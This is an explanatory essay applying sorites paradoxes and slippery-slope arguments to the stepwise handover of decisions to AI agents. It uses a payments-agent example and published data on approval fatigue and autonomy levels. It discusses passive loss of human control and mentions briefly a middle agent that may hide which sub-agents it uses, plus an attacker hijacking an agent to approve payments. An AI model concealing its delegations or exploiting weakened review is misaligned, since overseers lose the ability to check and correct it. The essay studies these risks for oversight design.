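# Sorites and Slippery-Slope Reasoning about Handing Control to AI in Small Steps

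## Delegation in small steps, and the two arguments made about it

Sorites reasoning and slippery-slope reasoning are two ways of arguing about a long series of small changes. Sorites reasoning takes its name from an ancient Greek puzzle about heaps of grain. Slippery-slope reasoning is familiar from ethics, law and politics, where people oppose a harmless-looking measure because of what may follow it. Both apply to the way people and organisations now hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually a little at a time. Each step can look reasonable at the time, but someone still has to judge whether the total was reasonable, or where the steps should have stopped.

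### What a person hands over

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, distinguishes this from merely splitting a job into parts, because delegating also assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. How much is handed over depends on the task. One feature the paper singles out is reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Sending an email to a customer needs stricter control than drafting one, because a person can discard a draft but cannot recall a sent email. Another feature is monitoring, which may be continuous, periodic or triggered only by some event.

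Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. With an agent, the difference between recommending an action and executing it becomes important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, treats the two as separate responsibilities because permission to act directly removes a chance for a person to check the action first.

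A person and an AI system can share decisions in many ways, from the person deciding everything to the system deciding everything. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum. A *delegation step* is one small increase in what an AI system may do without a person deciding or checking first. A *chain* is an ordered series of such steps, from a person making every decision to a person making none.

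Some steps in handing control to AI involve no change to the written rules. In 1997 the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep their formal sign-off. Control can also shift when the person who signs off stops checking. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control once that person's job is to rapidly endorse whatever the machine produces. Meaningful control depends on whether the person has the time, information and incentive to contest the output. A firm that tracks only its written permissions may therefore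 have handed over more control than it realizes.

### Why the handover goes by degrees

Part of the reason is prudence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access and independence in phases, so that operators find out its limits while a failure does little damage. It also recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's scope and when to roll it back. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *trust calibration* for the underlying idea that the trust someone places in a delegate should match what the delegate can do. It is hard to see how anyone could calibrate trust without starting small, so a gradual handover is not a sign that something has gone wrong.

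Habit also contributes to the gradual handover of control. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by their 750th session they do so over 40% of the time. However, Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt it more often.

Cost is another reason to delegate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy in which firms that decline to rely on AI fall behind those that do, and each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence. In its account, people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The passage is a forecast of where competition leads, and it outlines the process without measuring it. Saving time is also a good reason to delegate many things. Despite its warnings, *The social consequences of AI delegation* acknowledges that AI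 advice can improve poor decisions and can reach people who have no professional to turn to or cannot afford one.

Reliance on an AI agent can grow in small steps even when its permissions stay the same. In a warning scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts on the first day, and checks those permissions only then. Nobody makes another large decision after that, but other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output and rely on it more. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alarm.

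### The heap and the stepwise argument

Someone defending a chain of small delegations in hindsight can argue that each step was reasonable, so the result is too. This *stepwise argument* is sometimes good sense, but it has the form of a *sorites argument*, which moves by tiny steps from a clear case to an absurd conclusion.

The original sorites argument is about a heap (*soros* in Greek), and philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never makes the difference, so two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and so on up to a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out in its 2025 revision that the reasoning works equally well backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never matters, so one grain is a heap. The premise that a single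 grain never makes the difference can therefore be used to argue both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does.

That premise, called *tolerance*, is that a word which applies to one case also applies to any case that is only slightly different. Tolerance seems undeniable for any two neighbouring piles, but applying it across a million of them leads to an absurd conclusion. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about exactly where it fails.

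According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument of this kind needs an ordered series, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. People who call a stepwise argument fallacious tend to give little attention to the last condition. Nobody disputes it with heaps, because a million grains plainly are a heap and one grain is not. With delegation, people may disagree about whether the final arrangement is unacceptable. If an arrangement with no human review is fine, then small steps have led from one good arrangement to another and there is no paradox to solve. The stepwise argument fails only if the end of the chain is unacceptable, and finding that out requires examining the end directly, because inspecting the steps one at a time cannot show it.

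One remedy for a missing boundary is to set one. A *bright line* is a precise rule for when to stop, applied without weighing each case. FindLaw's legal dictionary entry *Bright Line* defines it as "a clear distinction that resolves a question or matter in dispute". For heaps, the rule might be that 10,000 grains make a heap and 9,999 do not. The exact number is arbitrary, but anyone who can count can apply the rule. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, bright lines make conduct more predictable and easier to test, but people or models may apply them badly in situations no one foresaw.

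### The slippery-slope argument

The opposite camp makes a *slippery-slope argument*, which holds that someone should refuse an acceptable step because it makes a much worse later step more likely. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, traces it in the literature on informal logic to Alfred Sidgwick, who in 1910 called it the "thin edge of the wedge" objection. Sidgwick wrote that once we begin on a certain course, there may be no reason for stopping anywhere in particular. Walton takes from the economists Rizzo and Whitman three features that he thinks all types of the argument share: a first decision that seems acceptable, a dangerous outcome, and a process leading from the first to the second. He also cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's definition, in which a slope exists wherever a decision you find appealing materially raises the chance that *others* will bring about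 one you oppose.

Volokh's word "others" matters for delegation because the manager who agrees to a small relaxation this year may intend to stop there, but may have left the firm by the time the question comes up again.

A person who makes this argument concedes that the first step may be harmless in itself, or even beneficial. They object only to what it leads to, so the argument is weak without a *mechanism*, the process by which taking one step raises the chance of the next.

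### How the two arguments mirror each other

The two arguments cover the same series of steps in opposite directions, and both depend entirely on the link between neighbouring steps. The defender starts with people deciding everything, which nearly everyone accepts, and argues on merit that each further arrangement is acceptable because it hardly differs from the one before. The critic starts with an objection to the far end of the series and extends it back to the first step, using a link based on conduct, that people who have adopted one arrangement are more likely to adopt the next.

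Neither connection implies the other. A step can be harmless and still make the next one easier to take, for example by leaving fewer trained reviewers on the staff. A step can also do real damage and so discourage everyone from going further. Showing that no single step did harm therefore does not answer a critic worried about momentum, and evidence of momentum does not show that the destination is bad.

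Belief in the defender's premise can itself be the mechanism that the critic needs. Suppose a manager approves the first reduction in review because so small a change cannot matter. That reason will be just as good for every later reduction of the same size, so a manager who believes it has no grounds for refusing any of them. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, bases his definition on a similar idea, that in a proper slippery-slope argument the first step means giving up a principle one would need to object to the later ones.

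A firm that lets its first unchecked action through has given up the principle that a person checks everything. It could still limit further delegation by replacing that principle with "a person checks everything that we could not undo". Replacing it with "one point less makes no difference" would set no limit, because the same reasoning would justify every further step.

### An example: one percentage point a month

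A firm runs an AI agent that pays suppliers, cancels orders and changes customers' accounts. At first, people review all of these actions before the agent takes them. Each month the reviewed share falls by one percentage point. Let *n* be the number of points removed so far, from 0 to 100, so that people review (100 − *n*)% of the actions. At *n* = 100, after eight years and four months, they review none.

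Review here means that a person with the time, knowledge and authority to stop an action looks at it before it happens. A reflexive click on "approve" does not count. Only *n* changes, though how much the firm knows about the agent can change too. A real firm would replace the underlying model several times in eight years, but we assume the agent stays the same to keep the question simple.

Write A(*n*) for "it is acceptable for the firm to leave *n*% of these actions without prior review". The stepwise argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

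1. A(0) is true.
2. For every *n* from 0 to 99, if A(*n*) is true, so is A(*n* + 1).
3. Therefore A(100) is true.

The slippery-slope argument against the first month looks like this:

1. A(100) is false.
2. Moving to *n* = 1 makes it materially more likely that the firm will end up at *n* = 100.
3. Therefore the firm should refuse to move to *n* = 1, even if A(1), taken alone, is true.

Both arguments depend mainly on the second premise. In the stepwise version, that premise is also stronger than it looks. If it holds for every *n*, then anyone who believes A(100) is false can apply it in reverse, down through 99 and 98, and conclude that A(0) is false, meaning that even full review is unacceptable. So a person who thinks that reviewing everything is acceptable and reviewing nothing is unacceptable has to reject the second premise for at least one *n*, though they may not be able to say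 which.

The defender will say that no month was a mistake. On Hinton's account of the critic's argument, the mistake was month 1, when the firm gave up the principle. Walton puts the danger later. On his account, the decision-maker can still stop early in the sequence but loses that ability somewhere in a grey area with unclear boundaries, which in this example could be anywhere in a wide middle stretch. Hinton objects that a warning about losing control at some unpredictable later point gives people little reason to refuse the first step. Even if no single month was a mistake, the schedule may have been, because it removes a point a month regardless of the review results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise tying every extension to evaluation and keeping the option of going back, which counts against the schedule. They also say that agents should not carry out high-impact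 actions without prior human approval. If the firm's "consequential" actions are high-impact in that sense, the agencies' advice implies that month 1 was the mistake, without relying on a slippery-slope argument.

Anyone judging a chain like this can first list the steps, test the claim that no single step matters, and add up the losses dismissed as negligible at each one. They can then look for whatever makes one step lead to the next and weigh the slippery-slope argument on that evidence. They can leave choosing a line until last, then hold it and revise it only when there is good reason to.

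## Writing down the steps: what is handed over, and how fast in practice

The claim "We are losing control of the payments agent" is too vague to test. To make it testable, someone at the firm has to go back through the settings, contracts and staffing records and list in a table every change that let the agent do more without a person deciding or checking first. Each row should give the date, what the agent could do before and after, who made the change and on what evidence, and what undoing it would take now. People who disagree about the claim can then argue about specific changes.

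Some rows will record changes that nobody at the firm decided on. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its individual and team plans start in a mode where an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. A team that had never changed the setting took a delegation step that day.

Other rows are hard to recover because few people keep records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did.

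### Five things that can move

A delegation step can move on at least five dimensions:

- the range of actions the agent may take at all
- how long it runs before a person looks in
- the share of its actions that people review first
- how far someone can reverse the effects
- who can take the step back, and at what cost

Some products already treat range and review as separate settings. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, so it has a tiny range and high independence. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a wide range and little independence.

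Suppose the firm in the review example halts its schedule at *n* = 10, so that people still review 90% of the agent's actions, and keeps to that figure for a year. On the dimension it tracks, the chain has stopped. The others might look like this:

| Dimension | Month 10 | Month 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of permitted actions | Pays existing suppliers, up to $5,000 | Pays new suppliers too, up to $50,000 |
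| Time running alone | An hour, during office hours | Overnight and at weekends |
| Share of actions reviewed | 90% | 90% |
| Reversibility | The bank can recall a payment for a day | Instant payments, no recall |
| Who can take the step back | The finance manager, by changing a setting | The firm, by hiring and training more reviewers |

The volume of work matters too. If the agent took 10,000 actions a month at the start of that year and 18,000 at the end, the number that nobody reviews has risen from 1,000 to 1,800, and the number reviewed has risen from 9,000 to 16,200. If the reviewers still have 500 hours a month between them, the time per action has dropped from 3 minutes 20 seconds to under 2 minutes. Review in this example means that someone has time to judge the action, so if this goes on, the 90% figure will stop being accurate.

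Tracking only the reviewed share can also make a change look worse than it is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer approval prompts when it may act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The reviewed share falls steeply, but the range of what the agent can do stays bounded if the sandbox is set up correctly. Clicking "always allow" also removes prompts, but it widens what the agent may do from then on, and the user may not notice.

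Even the reviewed share depends on who counts as a reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where it needs no approval. With manual approval, a person would have had to rule on the other 720. In OpenAI's Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent ruled on them and refused seven, and in three of those cases Codex stopped to ask the user. A person therefore dealt with 0.03% of the actions instead of 7.2%, while the share checked by either a person or an AI stayed the same. This is a delegation step even if the automated reviewer is more careful than a person, because a person no longer decides.

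### When the agent delegates too

The list is harder to keep once an agent can pass parts of its job to other agents. Suppose the payments agent asks a second agent to confirm a supplier's bank details, and the second agent asks a third to look them up. The firm's reviewer sees a proposed payment to a familiar supplier but not the search that produced the account number, and nobody counts that search when working out the reviewed share.

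Tomašev and colleagues point out that the person at the top often cannot monitor the last agent in such a line, because no agreement connects them and the agent in the middle may have reasons not to reveal whom it uses. They suggest that each agent should check the one below it and send a signed report upwards. The person then checks how well the middle agent does its checking. They also warn that if every agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misreading of what the person wanted can pass down the line unquestioned.

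Their remedies include letting an agent pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, and setting points at which it must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. Permission to sub-delegate deserves its own row whether or not a firm accepts those proposals, because it can widen the range of actions, lengthen the time without supervision and make the step harder to undo, all without changing the reviewed share.

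### Published scales of autonomy

Several published scales already rank how independently a machine works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a case where such a scale shaped regulation. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define each by the user's role:

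1. An operator directs everything.
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. A consultant gives preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off.
5. An observer can watch, and can press an emergency off-switch.

These levels help show who can reverse a step. A collaborator can take over the work at any time, but a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it instructions.

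These levels are much too coarse to track a chain of small steps, though. In the review example, people approve some of the agent's actions through the ninety-ninth month, so they arguably count as approvers until the last month, when they become observers. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds its five levels from four separate dimensions of authority, which is closer to a list of dimensions, but a firm that records only the level loses that detail.

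Level numbers can also mislead, because the same number means different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale of Feng and colleagues with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. At level 3, a person and an AI system work as equals on the Morris scale, while the agent leads and the user advises on the Feng scale. "We moved to level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the row names the scale.

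Wu and colleagues first tried a question based on the user-role levels, but people in their pilot found the options slow and hard to interpret, so they switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people granted, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing or planning. A firm that records one level for a whole department may be averaging over people who grant very different amounts of autonomy.

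A firm could still borrow a rule from the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Likewise, the firm would add a row to its list whenever an agent got a new tool, even if nobody had changed the approval settings.

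### What developers have measured

The best evidence on speed comes from coding agents. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Its researchers couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where they could.

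During the study period, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%, so the increase came from users who chose to turn the prompts off. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops.

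The longest turns also got longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so only a very small part of what people do with the tool was affected.

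The data on reversibility look more reassuring, since only 0.8% of the sampled customer actions appeared to be irreversible. But people were less involved in more complex work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest goals and 67% of actions on complex ones.

The loosening appears to have continued later in 2026, according to Anthropic's figures. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that most internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed, already ran in Auto-review mode, where the agent stops for human approval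 about 200 times less often.

### Earned trust or habit

Anthropic interprets its February data mainly as earned trust, with users learning what the agent can do, no longer approving every action, and stepping in when something needs redirecting. Usage by its own staff gives this some support. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *Hedwig* (2026) also fits this interpretation. It describes developers who discover how much oversight they want only by working with an agent, and who then want strict control over some files and light control over others.

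People may instead loosen their supervision because checking is tedious. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many requests may fall back on "heuristic approval", agreeing without real checks. A reviewer in that position can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without having meaningful control. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that tools should not treat it as a stable preference. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that covers five commercial agents, finds that often the only alternative to constant prompts is an AI reviewer that users can barely control.

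The February data do not show which of these readings is correct. They compare users with different amounts of experience, and anyone who completes 750 sessions in about five months is a heavy user who may have wanted Claude to work more independently from the start. The interruptions are also weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), and Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain more actions, these users could be interrupting less often per action.

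Approval rates don't settle the question either. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many click through by reflex. But OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved about 99% of the requests it handled, so the high rates may just mean that most requests are fine.

Testing whether people check what they approve requires a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the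 13.6% may well be too low for people guarding their own work. These limitations do not explain the decline over a session as easily, and the habit reading predicts that decline.

Wu and colleagues add evidence from people's real work, though it is self-reported and comes from a single survey, so it cannot show whether anyone's habits changed. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully, and the survey found no sign that they used more safeguards. This gives no support to the idea that people who delegate more are targeting their supervision better.

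For single permission prompts, then, habit looks like the better explanation, but that doesn't mean people have stopped checking altogether. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic, and Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action. People seem to check more when they are shown something they can check. A prompt to run a script often shows only the script's name, while approving it permits whatever code is inside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often either practice goes wrong.

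The firm with the payments agent could run its own version of the test by planting a few payments it knows to be wrong and recording how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 80% in month 10 and 20% in month 22, the firm has handed over a great deal of control in that year, even though it reviewed the same share of payments throughout.

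## Testing the claim that no single step makes a difference

When a firm lists its delegation steps, people will often reply that humans were in control at the start and no single step changed that, so humans are in control now. Testing this reply first requires defining "in control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people hold control at different levels, and that losing it at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it higher up. The payments firm may no longer decide which invoices go out on a given day but still decide what it spends in a year. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It also cites the International AI Safety Report on "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions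 until these become too complex or opaque to oversee in practice.

The threat to the payments firm is passive loss of control. We can say its people are in control if they can find out what the agent is about to do with the firm's money and stop it when they should. This definition is clearer than the word "control" alone, but it doesn't specify how many unreviewed payments are too many.

### The argument in two forms

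Write C(*n*) for "people are in control when the firm leaves *n*% of the agent's actions without prior review". In month 40, people review 60% of the actions. The conditional form of the argument has one premise for each step:

1. C(0).
2. If C(0), then C(1).
3. If C(1), then C(2).
4. And so on, up to: if C(99), then C(100).
5. Therefore C(100).

The induction form replaces the hundred conditionals with one general premise: for every *n* from 0 to 99, if C(*n*), then C(*n* + 1). The firm's argument about what is acceptable also takes this form.

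Both forms are valid in classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. The conditional form needs only a hundred uses of *modus ponens*, the rule that takes you from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The induction form also needs the rule that whatever holds of every number holds of each one. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, counts 9,999 uses of these two rules to get from a heap of 10,000 grains to a heap of one. She adds that the logician George Boolos shortened the proof to under seventy lines by adding two more standard rules. So in classical logic the length of the chain is no objection to the argument.

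Suppose the firm agrees that C(100) is false, because people who check nothing beforehand cannot stop a payment in time. Then, by classical logic, there must be a last month in which people were in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the line-drawing form of the sorites. Anyone who uses the word "control" competently seems both obliged to draw a line and forbidden to draw one.

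Nearly all philosophers avoid the paradox's conclusion by rejecting the general premise that no single step makes a difference. Graff argues that this alone doesn't solve the paradox, because a solution should also explain why nobody can name the step where the premise fails and why the premise seemed so convincing.

### One month at a time, in both directions

Philosophers call one version of the puzzle the forced march, a name that Åkerman credits to Horgan (1994). An auditor asks the finance manager about each month in order, and she must answer yes or no to whether people were in control. The manager says yes for month 0. If she never switches to no, she ends up claiming that people control an agent nobody checks. If she switches at month 46, the auditor can ask what was different about month 45.

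The philosopher Diana Raffman hypothesizes that the speaker's inclinations change all at once at the switch, so that if the auditor went back to month 45 or 43, the manager would now say no there too. An auditor who expects this would ask about the months in more than one order and write down every answer. Those answers would still not show when control ended. Åkerman finds arguments from the forced march inconclusive because we need a further principle, with its own support, to infer what a word applies to from what people say.

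Like the heap argument, the step-by-step argument works in reverse. If no single step makes a difference and people have no control in month 100, then they had none in month 0, when they reviewed every action. A firm that insisted on control would then have to switch the agent off. The same reasoning would forbid any delegation that someone could extend by small steps to an unacceptable end, which is nearly all delegation.

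Both arguments use the same premise, since "if C(45), then C(46)" is equivalent to "if not C(46), then not C(45)". A defender who relies on that premise cannot answer a critic who starts from the other end. A few philosophers, including Peter Unger, accept the negative versions and conclude that words like "heap" apply to nothing. On that view nobody is ever in control of an agent, which doesn't help a manager choose between 60% and 10% review.

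### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, from Chrysippus in the third century BC to Timothy Williamson in the 1990s, say that the general premise is false. On their view there is a last month in which people are in control, and vagueness is our ignorance of which month it is. People find this harder to believe of heaps than of straws on a camel's back or, to use an example from Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, of someone who keeps tugging your ear. One of the tugs will make you angry. Nobody can say in advance which one, but nobody concludes from this that you would stay calm however many tugs there were.

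The usual objection is that nothing seems able to fix a sharp boundary for a word like "control". Williamson answers that speakers' use of the word fixes it, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that nobody could recognise the right formula for deriving the boundary from use even if they came across it.

Williamson, who defends epistemicism, holds that knowledge of vague matters needs a margin for error. On this view, managers can know they are in control at month 40 only if they would still be in control at month 41, so in the last month of control nobody knows they still have it. A firm that wants to know it is in control therefore has to stop handing control to AI some way short of the boundary. Its managers would say "we can't see that anything has changed" on either side of the boundary, so their saying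 it doesn't show that they are still in control.

For a decision, an epistemicist can treat the unknown boundary like any other unknown fact and give it probabilities.

### Adding up small doubts

The manager may be nearly, but not completely, sure that each step leaves people in control. Ernest Adams worked out how such small doubts affect a long argument, and Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits him with seeing the importance of this. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability. Adams and Levine state that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

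Edgington explains the rule with a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long and holds two broken matches, laid lengthwise, of 0.9 and 0.8. Their combined length is 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The premises have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most their sum, 0.3. The same rule holds for any number of premises. A conclusion that follows from the premises is at least as probable as all of them being true together.

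If the manager is certain of C(0) and 99% sure of each conditional, the guaranteed minimum probability of control is 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90 after ten steps and 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0 after a hundred.

| Steps taken | Guaranteed minimum | If the chances multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The zero is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, not an estimate of it. A hundred conditionals at 99% give the conclusion no support by themselves, though people might still be in control for other reasons. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study this pattern more generally and describe how extra premises can widen the range of possible probabilities for a conclusion.

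How far the real figure lies above the floor depends on what the manager means by her 1%. She may mean that, if people are still in control this month, there is a 1% chance that the next step ends their control. The chances that control survives each step then multiply, which gives the right-hand column. Or she may mean that each step has a 1% chance, judged from the start, of being the one that ends control. Control can end only once, so these chances add up, which commits her to a 40% chance that it has ended by month 40 and certainty that it has ended by month 100.

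On this second reading, if losing control would cost the firm $3 million, each step has an expected cost of $30,000, even though the figures for any two neighbouring months look alike. The calculation assumes that cutting review further can't bring control back. That assumption is reasonable as long as every review is a real check, but it could fail if reviewers are tired, because people who check fewer actions may check them better.

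The induction form can hide this arithmetic by combining the hundred conditionals into one general premise. That premise is true only if all the conditionals are true, and being 99% sure of each one doesn't entitle a manager to be 99% sure of them all. If she is 99% sure of the general premise anyway, and certain of C(0), she will be 99% sure of the conclusion without good reason.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains why people make this mistake. They believe that a hundredth of an inch never decides whether a man is tall because it seems too little to matter, not because they have checked the heights one at a time. That reason supports the general claim directly. Managers probably come to believe in the same way that one percentage point never matters. An auditor can avoid this mistake by rejecting the general claim and asking for separate evidence for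 each step. The table of steps already needs a column for evidence, and it should be hard to write "too small to matter" there a hundred times.

### Partly in control

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so they would say there may be no hidden fact to be unsure about in month 40. The truth of "people are in control" might fall steadily from 1 in month 0 to 0 in month 100, making it 0.6 true in month 40. On the most common account, a conditional whose second half is less true than its first falls short of full truth by the difference. Each of the hundred conditionals is then 0.99 true, which explains why they all look acceptable.

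Edgington proposes that closeness to clear truth follows the rules of probability, so small shortfalls add up along the chain as small doubts do. Keefe objects that this account fails for the general premise that no single step makes a difference. Edgington's theory gives that premise a value of 0, so its being nearly true cannot be why people find it convincing. Keefe accepts that adding up doubts is good advice about uncertainty but denies that it supports a theory of vagueness based on degrees.

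The manager in month 40 has a more practical complaint, that she can't tell from "0.6 in control" whether to take the next step. She still has to decide how much control a given kind of payment needs and explain where the 0.6 came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with a word like "red", which depends on hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no fact about which of two patches is redder. The same is true of control. Reviewing 60% of payments when the bank can recall them may give her more or less control than reviewing 70% when it can't, and a single number hides that comparison.

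### True however you draw the line

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, think the meaning of "control" is incomplete. The word can reasonably be defined in many precise ways, such as requiring review of at least 70% of actions, or 50%, or 30%. A statement is true if it is true under all the reasonable definitions, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Under each definition, some month is the last month of control, so the general premise that no single step makes a difference is false. But the month varies with the definition, so it isn't true of any particular month that control ended then.

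Critics find it odd that "some month was the last" could be true when no month was the last. Graff adds that Fine never properly explains why people are so drawn to the general premise.

Keefe defends the theory as a guide to reasoning, on which we should argue only from premises that are true on every way of making the words precise. The premise "if people are in control at *n*, they are in control at *n* + 1" fails that test, but its reverse passes. For example, if people would be in control with 55% of actions reviewed, they are in control with 60% reviewed. So a manager who has established that people were in control at month 45 may rely on that for every earlier month, but not for any later one. If month 40 is a borderline case, she should not tell the board that people are in control, and a critic should not tell the board that they have lost control.

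Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies how someone should act when a fact that matters to the choice is indeterminate. He adapts a story from van Inwagen in which Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that will leave it indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a deal in which he pays perhaps $100 now and Omega receives thousands. If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, he could weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and with Williams's numbers he should take the deal. But because his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to weigh them by.

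Alpha might have a threshold, a size of prize above which he always invests. Williams thinks this answer fits epistemicism or a degree theory. He develops a different answer for someone who rejects both, in which Alpha picks arbitrarily and the pick then constrains his later choices. He is wary of applying the second answer to every kind of indeterminacy.

If Williams's theory does apply to delegation, the manager may count month 40 as a month in which people are in control, or not, and neither answer is a mistake. But if she counts it as out of control, she cannot then approve month 41 on the ground that people are in control that month. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory while defending the view that rationality imposes no rules that essentially link one time to another. On that view, her choice in month 40 doesn't bind her in month 41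 just because she made it, so a firm that wants consistency should write the choice down as a rule.

### A standard that moves

Contextualists think that what a vague word covers changes as people use it. When the manager compares months 40 and 41, she notices how similar they are and classes them together. On this view, each judgement is correct by the standard that applies when she makes it, but the argument fails because it combines a hundred judgements that she did not all make by the same standard.

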